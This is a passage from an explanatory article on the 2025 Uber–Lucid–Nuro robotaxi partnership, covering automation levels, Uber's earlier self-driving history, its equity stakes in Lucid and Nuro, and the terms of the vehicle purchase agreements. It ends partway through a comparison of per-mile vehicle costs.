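# The 2025 Uber–Lucid–Nuro robotaxi deal: investments, vehicle orders and the road to CES 2026

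## Robotaxis and the three companies before July 2025

In July 2025 the American ride-hailing company Uber agreed to invest in two smaller firms, Lucid and Nuro, and to offer their robotaxi on its app. Lucid, which makes luxury electric cars, would build the vehicle, and Nuro, a self-driving company, would supply the system that drives it. Uber and its fleet partners were to buy at least 20,000 of the cars over six years, and the companies hoped to launch in a large US city in late 2026. They showed the car at CES, the Las Vegas trade show, in January 2026. By December 2026 they had enlarged the order, begun tests on public roads near San Francisco with no trained operator in the car, and delayed the public launch to the first quarter of 2027.

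A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. In mid-2025, none of the three companies, Uber, Lucid and Nuro, could have run a robotaxi service alone. Each had spent years on one part of the problem, and Uber and Nuro had each tried a different plan first and given it up.

### Level 4 and driver assistance

Many cars on sale can steer and brake by themselves for long stretches, but that alone does not make them robotaxis. The industry usually classifies driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, a scale defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The level depends on whether a person or the system steers and controls speed, watches the road, and gets the car to safety when something breaks.

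At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must monitor the road throughout and be ready to take over at any time, with or without a warning. One example in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* is traffic jam assist, which keeps a car in its lane and behind the car ahead on a crowded freeway. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set areas and conditions and needs no human ready to take over.

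If a camera fails during a trip, the driver of a Level 2 car has to take control at once, and nobody is dealing with the problem if that driver is reading a text message. In a Level 4 car, the system has to handle the failure because everyone aboard is a passenger. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car in a city centre that responds to such a failure by switching on its hazard lights, pulling over to the shoulder, parking and summoning help.

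In that definition, "set areas and conditions" can include a boundary on a map, certain road types, daylight and dry weather. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades, so the label alone indicates little about how hard the driving is and nothing about how well the system drives. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level.

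Companies usually begin testing on public roads with a safety operator, a trained person in the driver's seat who can take control. Under SAE International's rules, a Level 4 system does not become Level 2 because an operator is present, since the level depends on how the finished product is intended to work. A company can therefore truthfully describe a car as Level 4 years before it is ready to run the car with nobody in the driver's seat.

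### What a robotaxi service requires

A robotaxi service needs vehicles, a driving system and riders, as well as someone to own the cars and to charge, clean and monitor them. In ordinary ride-hailing, the driver provides the car, fuels and cleans it, and notices when a passenger leaves a phone behind. Without a driver, some company has to organize and pay for each of those jobs. SAE International's list of fleet work also includes checking that cars are fit to go out, assisting them remotely, repairing them, and answering to police and emergency crews.

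On Uber's earnings call in early 2025, which Constellation Research's *Uber outlines its autonomous vehicle plan* summarizes, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi told investors that robotaxis needed a safety record well beyond that of humans, friendly regulation, affordable vehicles in large numbers, good operations on the ground, and a network that keeps the cars busy. He put the cost of existing robotaxis, which developers had made by adding sensors to ordinary cars, at more than $200,000 each. The need to keep cars busy was closest to Uber's interests. Demand for rides swings through the week, so a fleet large enough for Friday night sits idle on Tuesday morning, while a smaller one leaves people waiting on Friday. Uber's existing human drivers can meet the extra demand at peak times.

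The economic argument is sound, though it comes from the head of the company that would sell the solution. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has shown that Uber's network is useful but not indispensable. By November 2026, Waymo ran roughly 4,000 vehicles in more than a dozen metropolitan areas and offered them through Uber in only two cities (Maxwell, 2026, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*).

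In mid-2025 the three partners held the pieces as follows.

| Requirement | Uber | Lucid | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | None of its own | The Gravity, an electric SUV | None suited to passengers; it had stopped scaling up its own vehicles |
| Driving system | None; sold its self-driving unit in 2020 | Driver assistance only | The Nuro Driver, a Level 4 system |
| Riders | About 34 million trips a day | None | None |
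| Owning and running a fleet | Customer support and payments; wanted a role in cleaning, parking and vehicle rescue | None for robotaxis | Experience from delivery vehicles |

### Uber gives up its own system

Uber once planned to own the driving system itself. In December 2016, under its co-founder Travis Kalanick, it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permits that California required. The state ordered them off the streets about a week later, Maxwell recalls. Uber continued testing in Arizona, where its cars picked up passengers in 2017 with company engineers in the front seats. That year Uber also announced a non-binding plan to buy up to 24,000 Volvo SUVs designed for self-driving technology, VentureBeat reported, a number similar to its later plan for Lucid vehicles.

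On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking to make a crash less severe, leaving that to the safety operator. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

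The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber's self-driving unit for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a car drives itself well most of the time. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Streetsblog USA (2019), citing Bloomberg, reported that Uber had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months before the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the month of the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018).

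Uber resumed testing with two people in each car, but the programme was expensive and had achieved little. The Robot Report put total spending at nearly $3 billion and repeated a claim from The Information that the car could not go more than half a mile without a problem. Then the pandemic sharply reduced Uber's revenue. In December 2020 the company handed its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, to Aurora, a start-up developing a driving system for trucks and cars.

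In what was called a sale, Uber gave Aurora the unit and also invested $400 million in the company, and Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board (Aurora, 2020). Uber received 26% of Aurora in return for its investment, as Chapman and Hull reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020). The two companies also agreed to bring Aurora's system to Uber's app in later years. Uber's 2025 arrangement with Nuro is much like this one, in that Uber invests in another company's driving system and offers that company its riders.

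From then on, Uber looked for outside fleets to add to its network for rides, food delivery and freight. It later sold some of its shares in companies such as Aurora to fund similar investments, according to Reuters' *Uber to Invest $300 Million in EV Maker Lucid*. By July 2025, it had more than a dozen self-driving partnerships.

### Nuro turns from delivery robots to licensing

Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson, two veterans of Google's self-driving project, founded Nuro in 2016 to move goods. Its vehicles were small electric pods that drove on public roads and had no seats or steering wheel because they weren't meant to carry people, according to Tech Brew (2022). Uber became a customer in September 2022, when the two companies announced a ten-year partnership to deliver Uber Eats orders, starting in Houston and in Nuro's home town of Mountain View, California (Nuro, 2022). Uber therefore knew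 Nuro's people and technology well before the robotaxi deal, but only through food delivery.

The delivery business did not grow as Nuro had hoped. In 2023 the company stopped trying to build and scale up its own vehicles and concentrated on software. It also laid off hundreds of people in two rounds, Hope reported in *Self-Driving Tech Startup to License System to Automakers* (2024). In September 2024 it announced that it would begin licensing the Nuro Driver, its combination of sensors, computers and driving software, to carmakers and to companies that sell rides. For the first time the system would serve passenger vehicles at up to Level 4 automation, according to Nuro (2024).

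In The Verge article *Nuro is branching out into robotaxis and personally owned autonomous vehicles*, Hawkins called the step bold and risky. Driving errors in a robotaxi can injure its passengers, whereas a delivery pod carries only goods. As a licensing company, Nuro would also depend on others to build the cars and find the customers, and in September 2024 it had yet to show that anyone would put its system into passenger cars in large numbers.

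### Lucid and its Saudi owner

Lucid makes expensive electric cars in small numbers, producing 9,029 in 2024 (Lucid, 2025). Its first model was the Air sedan, and its second, the Gravity SUV, was new to the market at the time of the robotaxi deal. Lucid had also been developing driver assistance. The week of the deal, it announced hands-free driving and lane-change assistance for its customers, Reuters noted, and its interim chief executive, Marc Winterhoff, said that Lucid would keep working on its own autonomous technology. But it had no Level 4 system ready to carry passengers.

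Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) controls Lucid. PIF held 1.77 billion Lucid shares in the spring of 2025, based on figures in Arab News' *Uber overtakes Lucid as PIF's largest US equity holding by value*. That was about 58% of the 3.05 billion common shares outstanding reported in Lucid's *Proxy Statement* for that year. The fund has also kept Lucid supplied with cash through an affiliate, Ayar Third Investment Company, which agreed in August 2024 to provide up to $1.5 billion through purchases of new preferred stock and loans, Fortune (2024) reported.

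PIF also owns part of Uber. It invested $3.5 billion in June 2016, when Uber was still private, and the fund's managing director, Yasir Al Rumayyan, joined Uber's board (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Raises $3.5 Billion From Saudi Arabia*). At the end of June 2025, a little over two weeks before the deal, PIF held about $6.8 billion in Uber shares and about $3.7 billion in Lucid shares, according to Argaam's *A look at PIF's holdings of US equities in Q2 2025*.

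PIF can outvote all of Lucid's other common shareholders combined, while in Uber it is one minority shareholder among many. Owning shares in both companies gave the fund a reason to welcome a deal in which Uber would invest in Lucid and buy its cars. This does not show that PIF arranged one, and Uber had enough commercial reasons of its own to make such a deal.

### Why each company had reason to sign

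Uber's main worry was being left out of the robotaxi business. According to Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Uber Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?*, a robotaxi partner could let Uber do without some of its human drivers and keep far more of each fare, but a robotaxi company that quickly put its own cars on the road could take Uber's business away. In February 2025, Tesla looked like the biggest such threat, according to Fortune (2025). It planned to start trials in Austin that June. Waymo was both a partner and a rival. Under the Lucid and Nuro deal, by contrast, Uber or its fleet partners would own the cars and only Uber's riders could book them, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber, Lucid and Nuro Team Up on Robotaxis* (2025).

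According to Winterhoff, Uber also chose the Gravity because Lucid could install the self-driving hardware in its own factory. Winterhoff had an interest in promoting the car, but factory installation does address Khosrowshahi's complaint five months earlier about the price of adding sensors to finished cars.

The deal appealed to Lucid because it offered a large, well-known buyer and sales that did not depend on persuading wealthy households one at a time. Winterhoff had told investors in May that talks with partners about a self-driving Gravity were well advanced. In July he described the deal as a stepping stone from Lucid's existing work in electric vehicles and licensing into partnerships in other areas.

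Nuro arguably needed the deal most. Its licensing plan was less than a year old, and it had no passenger car and no riders. In 2022 it had declined to tell Tech Brew how many delivery vehicles it was running. Under the deal, its system would be used in a planned fleet of at least 20,000 cars.

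## Uber's investments in Lucid and Nuro

Under the July 2025 deal, Uber would buy shares in Lucid straight away, and Uber or its fleet partners would later buy cars from Lucid. The share purchase was an equity investment, so Uber would pay cash for newly created shares and become a part-owner of Lucid. It would have no right to get the cash back, and the value of its stake would rise and fall with the share price.

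Uber spent all of the $300 million it pledged in July 2025 on shares. Uber and its partners would still have to pay separately for the 20,000 vehicles.

### The $300 million share purchase

Lucid and an Uber subsidiary, SMB Holding Corporation, signed the share agreement on 16 July 2025, the same day as the first vehicle contract. Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), which listed American companies file after a major event, includes the agreement's text. The two companies set the price at $2.1874 a share, the average for the 30 trading days before signing, so Uber's $300 million bought 137,151,217 shares, a little over 4% of the company.

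The formula used only past prices, so Uber did not pay for the jump in Lucid's shares when the news came out on 17 July. Electrek reported that Winterhoff, Lucid's interim chief executive, called that jump "a vote of confidence".

Uber could not complete the purchase immediately because American antitrust law requires the parties to some large share purchases to notify the government and then wait. The agreement gave Uber and Lucid 20 business days to file and had them split the fee equally. Neither company had to go to court or sell a business to win approval.

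Either company could call off the share purchase before it closed if the vehicle contract ended first. After closing, the share agreement gave Uber no way to reclaim its money if the robotaxi came late or never came. Lucid (2025) announced the closing on 4 September.

Uber also agreed that for 18 months after closing, until about March 2027, it would not sell or pledge the shares without Lucid's consent. During that period, it also may not use short sales or swaps to hedge against a fall in their price. The only exceptions are gifts, transfers to Uber's affiliates, and a takeover that Lucid's board approves and that is open to every shareholder.

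Lucid said the money would pay for general corporate purposes and "non-recurring engineering costs", the one-off expense of turning the Gravity into the Gravity Plus. The contract uses that name for a Gravity built with self-driving hardware for Uber. Winterhoff told Bloomberg that part of the $300 million would go to developing the self-driving technology with Nuro, Electrek reported.

### The investment in Nuro

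Much less is public about Uber's investment in Nuro, a private company. In their July 2025 press release, the three companies said Uber planned "multi-hundred-million dollar investments" in both Nuro and Lucid, but gave no separate figure for Nuro. Uber's law firm, Morrison Foerster, described the sums in almost the same words but listed separate teams of lawyers for the two investments, so the Nuro purchase was a separate transaction.

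In August 2025 Nuro announced that it had completed a $203 million funding round at a $6 billion valuation. Uber took part, and the chipmaker Nvidia joined as a new investor.

The following June, *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro* (Vimal, 2026) put Uber's total commitment higher, at close to $500 million in direct investments and funding tied to milestones. The whole 2025 round raised less than half that amount, so if the figure is right, most of the money must have come from outside the round or is still to come. Uber would also have committed about as much to Nuro as to Lucid. However, the figure comes from a press report and does not show how much cash Nuro has received.

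Uber's investment in Nuro uses milestone funding, meaning Uber pays in instalments as Nuro reaches agreed goals, which are not public. If Nuro falls short, Uber can hold back the next instalment. Uber does not have this protection in its Lucid agreement, because Lucid received its $300 million in a single payment before it had built a robotaxi for sale.

### The April 2026 financing

By the spring of 2026 Lucid needed more money. In the first quarter it built 5,500 cars and delivered only 3,093. It estimated an operating loss of about $1 billion on revenue of a little over $280 million, according to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 14 April. That day it announced plans to raise $1.05 billion from three sources:

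| Investor | Amount | What the investor received |
|---|---|---|
| Ayar, PIF's affiliate | $550 million | Preferred stock with a 9% annual dividend, convertible into common shares at $10.816 each |
| Public offering | $300 million | 36 million common shares |
| Uber | $200 million | 24,038,462 common shares |

Uber bought the shares alongside a second vehicle contract that raised its total commitment from 20,000 to 35,000 vehicles. Lucid said it would spend the money on designing and developing the Midsize Plus, the self-driving version of its planned smaller model, and this time did not list general corporate spending as a purpose. Uber again agreed not to sell its new shares for 18 months, until about October 2027.

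PIF got better protection than Uber did. Uber holds common stock, which ranks behind preferred stock, so if Lucid were wound up, Ayar would collect on its preferred shares before Uber received anything. The preferred shares also accrue a dividend whether or not Lucid's share price rises.

In August Lucid registered Uber's 24 million shares from April for resale. Lucid (2026) said it did so solely to meet its contractual obligations to Uber and Ayar. The registration allows a later public sale but does not shorten the 18-month period.

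### How much of Lucid Uber owns

On 20 April 2026, Uber disclosed that it held 37,753,583 Lucid shares. Electrek's *Uber (UBER) now owns 11.5% of Lucid (LCID)* (2026) gives the stake as 11.5%, based on about 327.7 million shares outstanding.

That count appears to leave out the new shares Lucid was issuing that month. Adding Uber's 24 million and the public offering's 36 million brings the total to about 388 million, which would make Uber's stake about 9.7%. Lucid's market value in the autumn, divided by its share price, also suggests a total nearer 400 million than 330 million. A little under 10% is therefore probably closer to what Uber has owned since the financing than the published 11.5%.

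### What the shares cost and what they are worth

Uber paid $8.32 each for the April shares ($200 million divided by 24,038,462 shares). The underwriters of the public offering paid $8.112 per share, so Uber got no discount for being a partner.

The share count and price for the first purchase need adjusting because Lucid later carried out a 1-for-10 reverse split, replacing every ten shares with one. The split raised the price of each share tenfold and left each owner's percentage unchanged, except that Lucid paid cash for fractions of a share. Lucid said it hoped a higher share price would appeal to a broader range of investors.

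Subtracting the April shares from Uber's disclosed total leaves 13,715,121, which matches the first purchase in the 2025 filing. Uber originally agreed to buy 137,151,217 shares at $2.1874 each, equivalent to 13,715,121 shares at about $21.87 after the one-for-ten reverse split, with the fraction dropped. Uber therefore seems to have neither bought nor sold any other Lucid shares between the two deals.

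The shares have since lost most of their value. On 7 December 2026 they fell 12.4% in a day to about $2.36, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Drops 12.4% to $2.36, Nearing Sub-$1B Market Cap* (2026). At that price Uber's position looks like this:

| | First purchase | Second purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount paid | $300 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Shares, after the split | 13,715,121 | 24,038,462 | 37,753,583 |
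| Cost per share | $21.87 | $8.32 | $13.24 |
| Value at $2.36 | $32 million | $57 million | $89 million |
| Change | −89% | −72% | −82% |

Uber has lost about $411 million on paper, and the resale limits still apply to every share.

Investors had welcomed the first deal but were much less enthusiastic about the second. Lucid's shares fell 32%, from $9.96 on 2 April 2026 to $6.75 on 20 April, and analysts at TD Cowen and Baird cut their price targets. Electrek attributed the fall to fear of dilution, meaning that each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company. That probably explains some of the fall, but Lucid had also just disclosed the $1 billion operating loss and a quarter in which it sold little more than half of what it built. Either could have lowered the price without any new shares.

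Lucid's share price recovered somewhat when the size of Uber's holding became public, Sherwood News reported in *Lucid climbs after size of Uber stake revealed*. But the shares set another low of $3.02 on 30 October, and by December the company was worth less than $1 billion. PIF alone had invested about $9.5 billion by April, according to Sherwood News.

### Does the investment secure Uber's supply of cars?

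The Lucid stake has done badly as a financial investment. The better argument for it is that Uber was securing a supply of robotaxis that it could not build itself. For that to work, Lucid has to spend the cash on the robotaxi programme and survive long enough to build the cars. The shares add something beyond the cash only if they also give Uber some say in what Lucid does.

#### Whether the cash reaches the robotaxi

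This is reasonably well supported. Lucid named the robotaxi as a use for the money both times, and engineering was the obvious early expense because the Gravity needed new hardware before Nuro's system could drive it.

The 2025 share agreement does not require Lucid to spend the money on the robotaxi. The stated uses of the money also included general corporate purposes, which cover almost anything. If Lucid would have paid for the robotaxi engineering anyway, Uber's $300 million freed the same amount for something else.

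#### Whether Lucid survives

Lucid is still losing money quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $350 million and lost $2.74 a share under standard accounting rules, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). With about 390 million shares, that is a loss of roughly $1.1 billion.

Lucid's survival depends more on cash than on accounting losses. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that Lucid's free cash flow was about minus $1.04 billion for the quarter. Free cash flow is the cash left after running the business and investing in factories and equipment. At that rate, Lucid would use up Uber's $500 million in about 44 days.

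Lucid (2026) reported that it had used 30% less cash than in the second quarter. Part of its plan was to stop building cars it could not sell. Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%* that Lucid cut production by 38%, to 2,954 vehicles, and delivered 3,806. Selling existing stock brings in cash without the cost of building more, but only until the stock runs out.

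Lucid ended September with about $2 billion in available funds, including loans it could still draw. PIF then agreed to lend another $1.75 billion, bringing the total to $3.75 billion. Lucid expects this to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. At its third-quarter rate of spending, the money would run out around the end of August 2027, so Lucid must cut its cash use by at least another 10% or so to meet that forecast.

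Even if Lucid manages that, its current funds are due to run out too early for much of Uber's order, about a year before it aims to start building the Midsize Plus in late 2028. Lucid will almost certainly have to raise more money before it can build those cars, which Uber's second investment was meant to help develop.

PIF is the most likely source of funding. During 2026 the fund and its affiliate agreed to provide $2.8 billion: $550 million for preferred stock, and loan increases of $500 million in April and $1.75 billion in November. Uber put in $200 million over the same period. In April PIF also dropped the loan's requirement that Lucid keep a minimum amount of funds available, and Lucid drew $800 million of the loan in July.

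PIF has good reasons to keep funding Lucid. It has already spent billions on the company, which expects to open a factory in Saudi Arabia in early 2027. But PIF has kept Lucid in business one financing at a time, and Uber's supply of Lucid vehicles depends on PIF's willingness to provide more money.

If PIF stopped funding Lucid, Uber's Lucid shares would give it little protection. By 24/7 Wall St.'s figures, Lucid's liabilities exceeded its assets by $2.1 billion at the end of September. In a bankruptcy, lenders and preferred shareholders would be paid before common shareholders, who would probably get nothing. Uber's shares would not entitle it to any of Lucid's cars or to the factory.

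#### Whether a minority stake gives influence

Electrek argued that Uber's stake of around a tenth of Lucid gives Uber "significant influence over Lucid's direction". The stake certainly gives Uber an interest in Lucid's performance, and a chief executive will usually talk to a shareholder of that size.

Uber has little formal power over Lucid. The 2025 agreement gives it no seat on Lucid's board and no veto over the company's decisions. Lucid's summary of the April purchase mentions Uber's right to have its shares registered for resale but no board seat. PIF controls a majority of the votes, so Uber cannot win a shareholder vote that the fund opposes. Uber also cannot put pressure on management by threatening to sell, as minority shareholders often do, because it has agreed not to sell until 2027.

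Uber's bargaining power with Lucid comes mostly from being a customer rather than a shareholder. Lucid is struggling to sell its cars to the public, and Uber has promised to take tens of thousands if Lucid meets the conditions. Uber was also in a strong position in April 2026, when Lucid wanted both cash and a larger order.

The investment probably helped get the robotaxi designed sooner, but it has done much less to guarantee that Lucid will still be in business to build it.

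### Is Uber financing its own supplier?

The deal is circular, and this is an obvious objection to it. Investors take a large order as evidence that an outsider has looked at the product and wants it, but that evidence is weaker when the buyer is also investing in the seller. Uber's order made Lucid look like a stronger business, which helped the value of Uber's stake in Lucid, and Uber's cash helped pay for the car it had ordered. PIF owns shares in both Uber and Lucid, which makes the deal more circular.

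Lucid presented the investment differently. When the purchase closed, Winterhoff described it as the latest case of "a third-party validating our highly advanced technical platform". In its April 2026 filing, Lucid described the second purchase as "further deepening the relationship" between the two companies. Both statements have some merit, but they are in tension, because Uber counts less as a third party as its relationship with Lucid deepens.

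Uber is a customer investing in its supplier, Lucid. The most worrying circular deals work the other way, with a supplier giving a customer money to buy its products and then reporting that money as sales. Lucid does not record money from selling shares as revenue, and Uber or its fleet partners must still pay the full price of every car. Even at an illustrative $50,000 each, 35,000 vehicles would cost $1.75 billion, three and a half times what Uber has spent on shares.

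So the deal does not inflate Lucid's sales. Uber's $500 million investment is also evidence that it wanted the car. The second purchase is arguably stronger evidence than the first, because Uber had by then worked with Lucid for nine months. But the public record is equally consistent with a less flattering explanation, that Uber bought more shares to protect its first $300 million and a robotaxi programme it could not easily move to another carmaker.

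The objection is stronger on risk. If Lucid failed, Uber would lose whatever its shares were still worth as well as its supply of cars, while a company that only bought cars would risk just the supply. Uber's Nuro investment might also lose some value, because the Lucid Gravity is the car Nuro's system is meant to drive for Uber.

Uber could still gain overall if Lucid delivers the cars. Its $411 million paper loss on Lucid is about $11,700 per vehicle if spread over 35,000 vehicles. Khosrowshahi put the cost of an existing robotaxi at $200,000 or more, so even a modest saving on each vehicle would cover that loss. If Lucid delivers only 5,000, the loss rises to about $82,000 per vehicle.

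## The commitment to buy 20,000 Lucid vehicles

How much Uber gains from backing Lucid depends on how many cars Lucid delivers. Uber agreed to buy 20,000 vehicles if Lucid met certain conditions. In April 2026, the two companies added a contract for a cheaper model, which can replace up to half of them.

### Aiming to deploy, agreeing to buy and placing an order

A company that aims to deploy 20,000 cars has announced a plan and can stop at 5,000 without breaking a promise. A company with a conditional obligation to buy must buy the cars, but only if the seller does its part. A firm order specifies a batch of cars and where and when they will be delivered, so the manufacturer can schedule production around it.

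According to the July 2025 press release (Lucid, 2025), Uber "aims to deploy 20,000 or more Lucid vehicles" over six years. Deploying vehicles means putting them into service, so this wording does not commit Uber to buying any. The release also carried the usual legal warning that investors must not treat its forecasts, including the number of vehicles, as guarantees.

The first production agreement, signed the day before, goes further by obliging Uber and its chosen fleet operators to buy vehicles. Under the text Lucid filed in July 2025, they "will purchase from Lucid not less than" 20,000 Gravity Plus vehicles, subject to Lucid's own performance.

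Uber or a fleet operator places firm orders later, by issuing purchase orders under a set of fleet purchase terms that also define a "binding forecast" of future orders. Lucid redacted those terms entirely, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead Uber must commit to particular cars or whether it can cancel. Neither of Lucid's two filings contains a completed order, though the list of attachments to the April 2026 contract includes a sample order form.

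Lucid has described the commitment inconsistently. In its August results for the second quarter of 2025, Lucid (2025) wrote that Uber would deploy "a minimum of 20,000 Lucid Gravity vehicles". When Uber's share purchase closed a month later, Lucid went back to writing that Uber "aims to deploy" them. The August wording overstated even the contract, because Uber already had an option to replace up to 10,000 of the Gravity vehicles with other purchases.

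### What the first production agreement requires

Only Uber and Lucid signed the agreement, so fleet operators have no obligation to Lucid under it. They may buy some or all of the cars, and their purchases count towards the minimum quantity. If they buy too few, Lucid would presumably have to seek a remedy from Uber.

Uber has six years to buy the 20,000 vehicles, starting when Lucid's factory begins building Gravity Plus vehicles for delivery. The companies targeted late 2026 for the start of production, and any delay moves the deadline back by the same amount. Uber must buy the first 10,000 within a period whose length Lucid redacted, and the other 10,000 by the end of the six years.

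Lucid must comply with the contract and be able to supply as many vehicles as Uber and its operators forecast. Lucid's summary of the agreement also lists requirements to meet quality thresholds, fill orders on time and keep producing the ordinary Gravity.

Lucid largely controls that last condition. It may stop making the ordinary Gravity whenever it chooses, and may then stop making the Gravity Plus too. It must give Uber notice and, if Uber asks, negotiate in good faith to extend production. If Lucid cannot extend production and Uber is not on course to reach the minimum, Uber no longer has to buy the remaining cars. So Uber has no guarantee of getting 20,000 vehicles either, because Lucid could drop the robotaxi version along with the ordinary Gravity if the latter sells badly to the public.

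Much of the contract is not public. Lucid redacted:

- the price of each car and the formula for calculating it
- the production and delivery schedules
- the deadline for the first 10,000 cars
- the consequences of a delay
- the limits on what either company can recover in damages
- two grounds on which Uber may reduce the minimum quantity.

Lucid says it omitted the missing passages because they are confidential and "not material". It is hard to accept that the grounds on which Uber could shrink the order are not material, since an investor can't judge how firm the commitment is without them.

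A dispute goes first to a joint committee with two representatives from each company, then to a senior executive on each side. If they fail to agree, a single arbitrator in San Francisco decides the matter, and the companies must keep the proceedings confidential. The arbitrator may award only money, and so could not order Uber to take delivery of cars.

Either company may also end the contract if the other goes bankrupt or commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within a set time. The minimum-quantity clauses do not survive termination, so Uber would have no further duty to buy, though Lucid might still claim for a breach that happened before the contract ended.

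### The second production agreement

At Lucid's investor day in March 2026, Lucid and Uber were finalizing a deal to expand their arrangement by deploying the planned Midsize at a scale similar to the Gravity programme, according to a company announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP. They signed the second production agreement on 14 April.

| | First production agreement | Second production agreement |
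|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Gravity Plus | Midsize Plus |
| Minimum quantity | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Target for start of production | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Period for buying | Six years from start of production, with an earlier target for the first 10,000 redacted | Six years from start of production |
| Grounds for Uber to reduce the minimum | Two, both redacted, besides the offset | Three, all redacted |

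The conditions are much the same as for the Gravity Plus: enough volume, adequate quality, timely delivery and continued production of the ordinary Midsize. For purchases outside the United States, Lucid also listed the condition that it can obtain and keep the necessary permits, licences or approvals. The companies have spoken of a worldwide service from the beginning, and a foreign regulator's refusal could reduce what Uber has to buy.

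Some terms of the April contract, such as dates or quantities, may have changed. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists a one-page "Amendment #1" to the contract that Lucid filed with a quarterly report.

### How 20,000 and 25,000 make 35,000

The two minimums add up to 45,000 vehicles, but Lucid put Uber's combined commitment at 35,000. The total is lower because when Uber buys one model, it reduces its obligation to buy the other.

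Each Midsize Plus that Uber buys towards its 25,000 reduces the number of Gravity Plus vehicles it must buy by one, up to 10,000. To count, the Midsize must be bought within six years of the start of Gravity Plus production. The offset applies only to Gravity vehicles 10,001 to 20,000, and the contract explicitly excludes the first 10,000.

The combined minimum is 45,000 vehicles minus the number of Midsize vehicles bought in time, with the subtraction capped at 10,000. If Uber uses the whole offset, it has to buy 10,000 Gravity vehicles, half the original number, and 25,000 Midsize vehicles. The offset rule and the 35,000 total are in the filing, but it is an inference that Uber will end up with only 10,000 Gravity vehicles, because that depends on when Lucid builds the Midsize.

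If Gravity Plus production starts in late 2026, the offset period ends in late 2032. Midsize production is due to start in late 2028, leaving about four years for Midsize purchases to cancel Gravity ones. To use the whole offset, Uber would need to buy an average of 2,500 Midsize vehicles a year in that time. Buying 25,000 evenly over six years means about 4,167 a year, which leaves some room for delay. The results below assume that even pace, a Gravity start in late 2026 and no other reductions.

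| Midsize production starts | Midsize bought by late 2032 | Minimum Gravity purchases | Combined minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2028 | 16,667 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Late 2030 | 8,333 | 11,667 | 36,667 |
| Late 2031 | 4,167 | 15,833 | 40,833 |
| Late 2032 or later | 0 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Never | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

A late Midsize formally increases the number of cars Uber must buy, but Uber would have strong reasons to resist taking thousands of extra Gravity vehicles because Lucid was late, and the delay might itself give Uber grounds to cut the minimum. The last row is more important. If Lucid never builds the Midsize, the commitment falls back to the original 20,000 Gravity vehicles.

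The July 2025 contract let Uber replace half of the Gravity order, although Lucid redacted what the replacement could be. So Uber was never committed to buying all 20,000 vehicles as Gravitys, the expensive model. The April 2026 agreement specified an alternative in exchange for a larger total order.

### How large the order is for Lucid

An order of 20,000 vehicles over six years averages about 3,333 a year. In the second quarter of 2025, just before the deal, Lucid delivered 3,309 vehicles and built 3,863. Uber's purchases would therefore add about one quarter's worth of deliveries each year, which is valuable to a small carmaker but far from enough to fill its factory.

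Lucid's output has since fallen from 5,500 vehicles in the first quarter of 2026 to 2,954 in the third. At the third-quarter rate, 3,333 robotaxis would use about 28% of a year's output.

In August 2025 Lucid also had to lower its production forecast for the year, from 20,000 vehicles to a range of 18,000 to 20,000. In April 2026 it still expected to build 25,000 to 27,000 that year. After its first and third quarters, it would have had to build more than 16,500 in the other two quarters to reach even the bottom of that range, which is very unlikely given its recent record.

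The 35,000 total is 75% larger than the July 2025 order, but the annual increase is smaller because the buying period is longer. If production of each model starts on target, the two contracts will run for eight years, from late 2026 to late 2034. That averages 4,375 vehicles a year, about 31% more than before. Lucid also cannot deliver most of the vehicles until the Midsize exists.

Uber's purchases will almost certainly be uneven, with most likely to come in the later years of each contract. A new robotaxi service starts with a small fleet, and Uber has good reason to see how the cars perform before it buys thousands more. That timing does little for Lucid's cash problem in 2026 and 2027.

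### The move to a cheaper car

The Midsize is attractive for its price. In the April 2026 announcement, which Lucid's law firm O'Melveny (2026) reproduced, Lucid said it planned a starting price below $50,000 and expected smaller battery packs to give the car a range similar to its competitors'. Khosrowshahi said the Midsize offered "an even clearer path to stronger unit economics", meaning a better profit on each car or trip.

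A rough calculation gives an idea of the saving. Assume that a Gravity costs $79,900 and a Midsize $50,000, that each runs for 300,000 miles, and that neither is worth anything afterwards:

| | Gravity | Midsize |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $79,900 | $50,000 |
| Assumed lifetime | 300,000 miles | 300,000 miles |
| Vehicle cost per mile | 26.6 cents | 16.7 cents |

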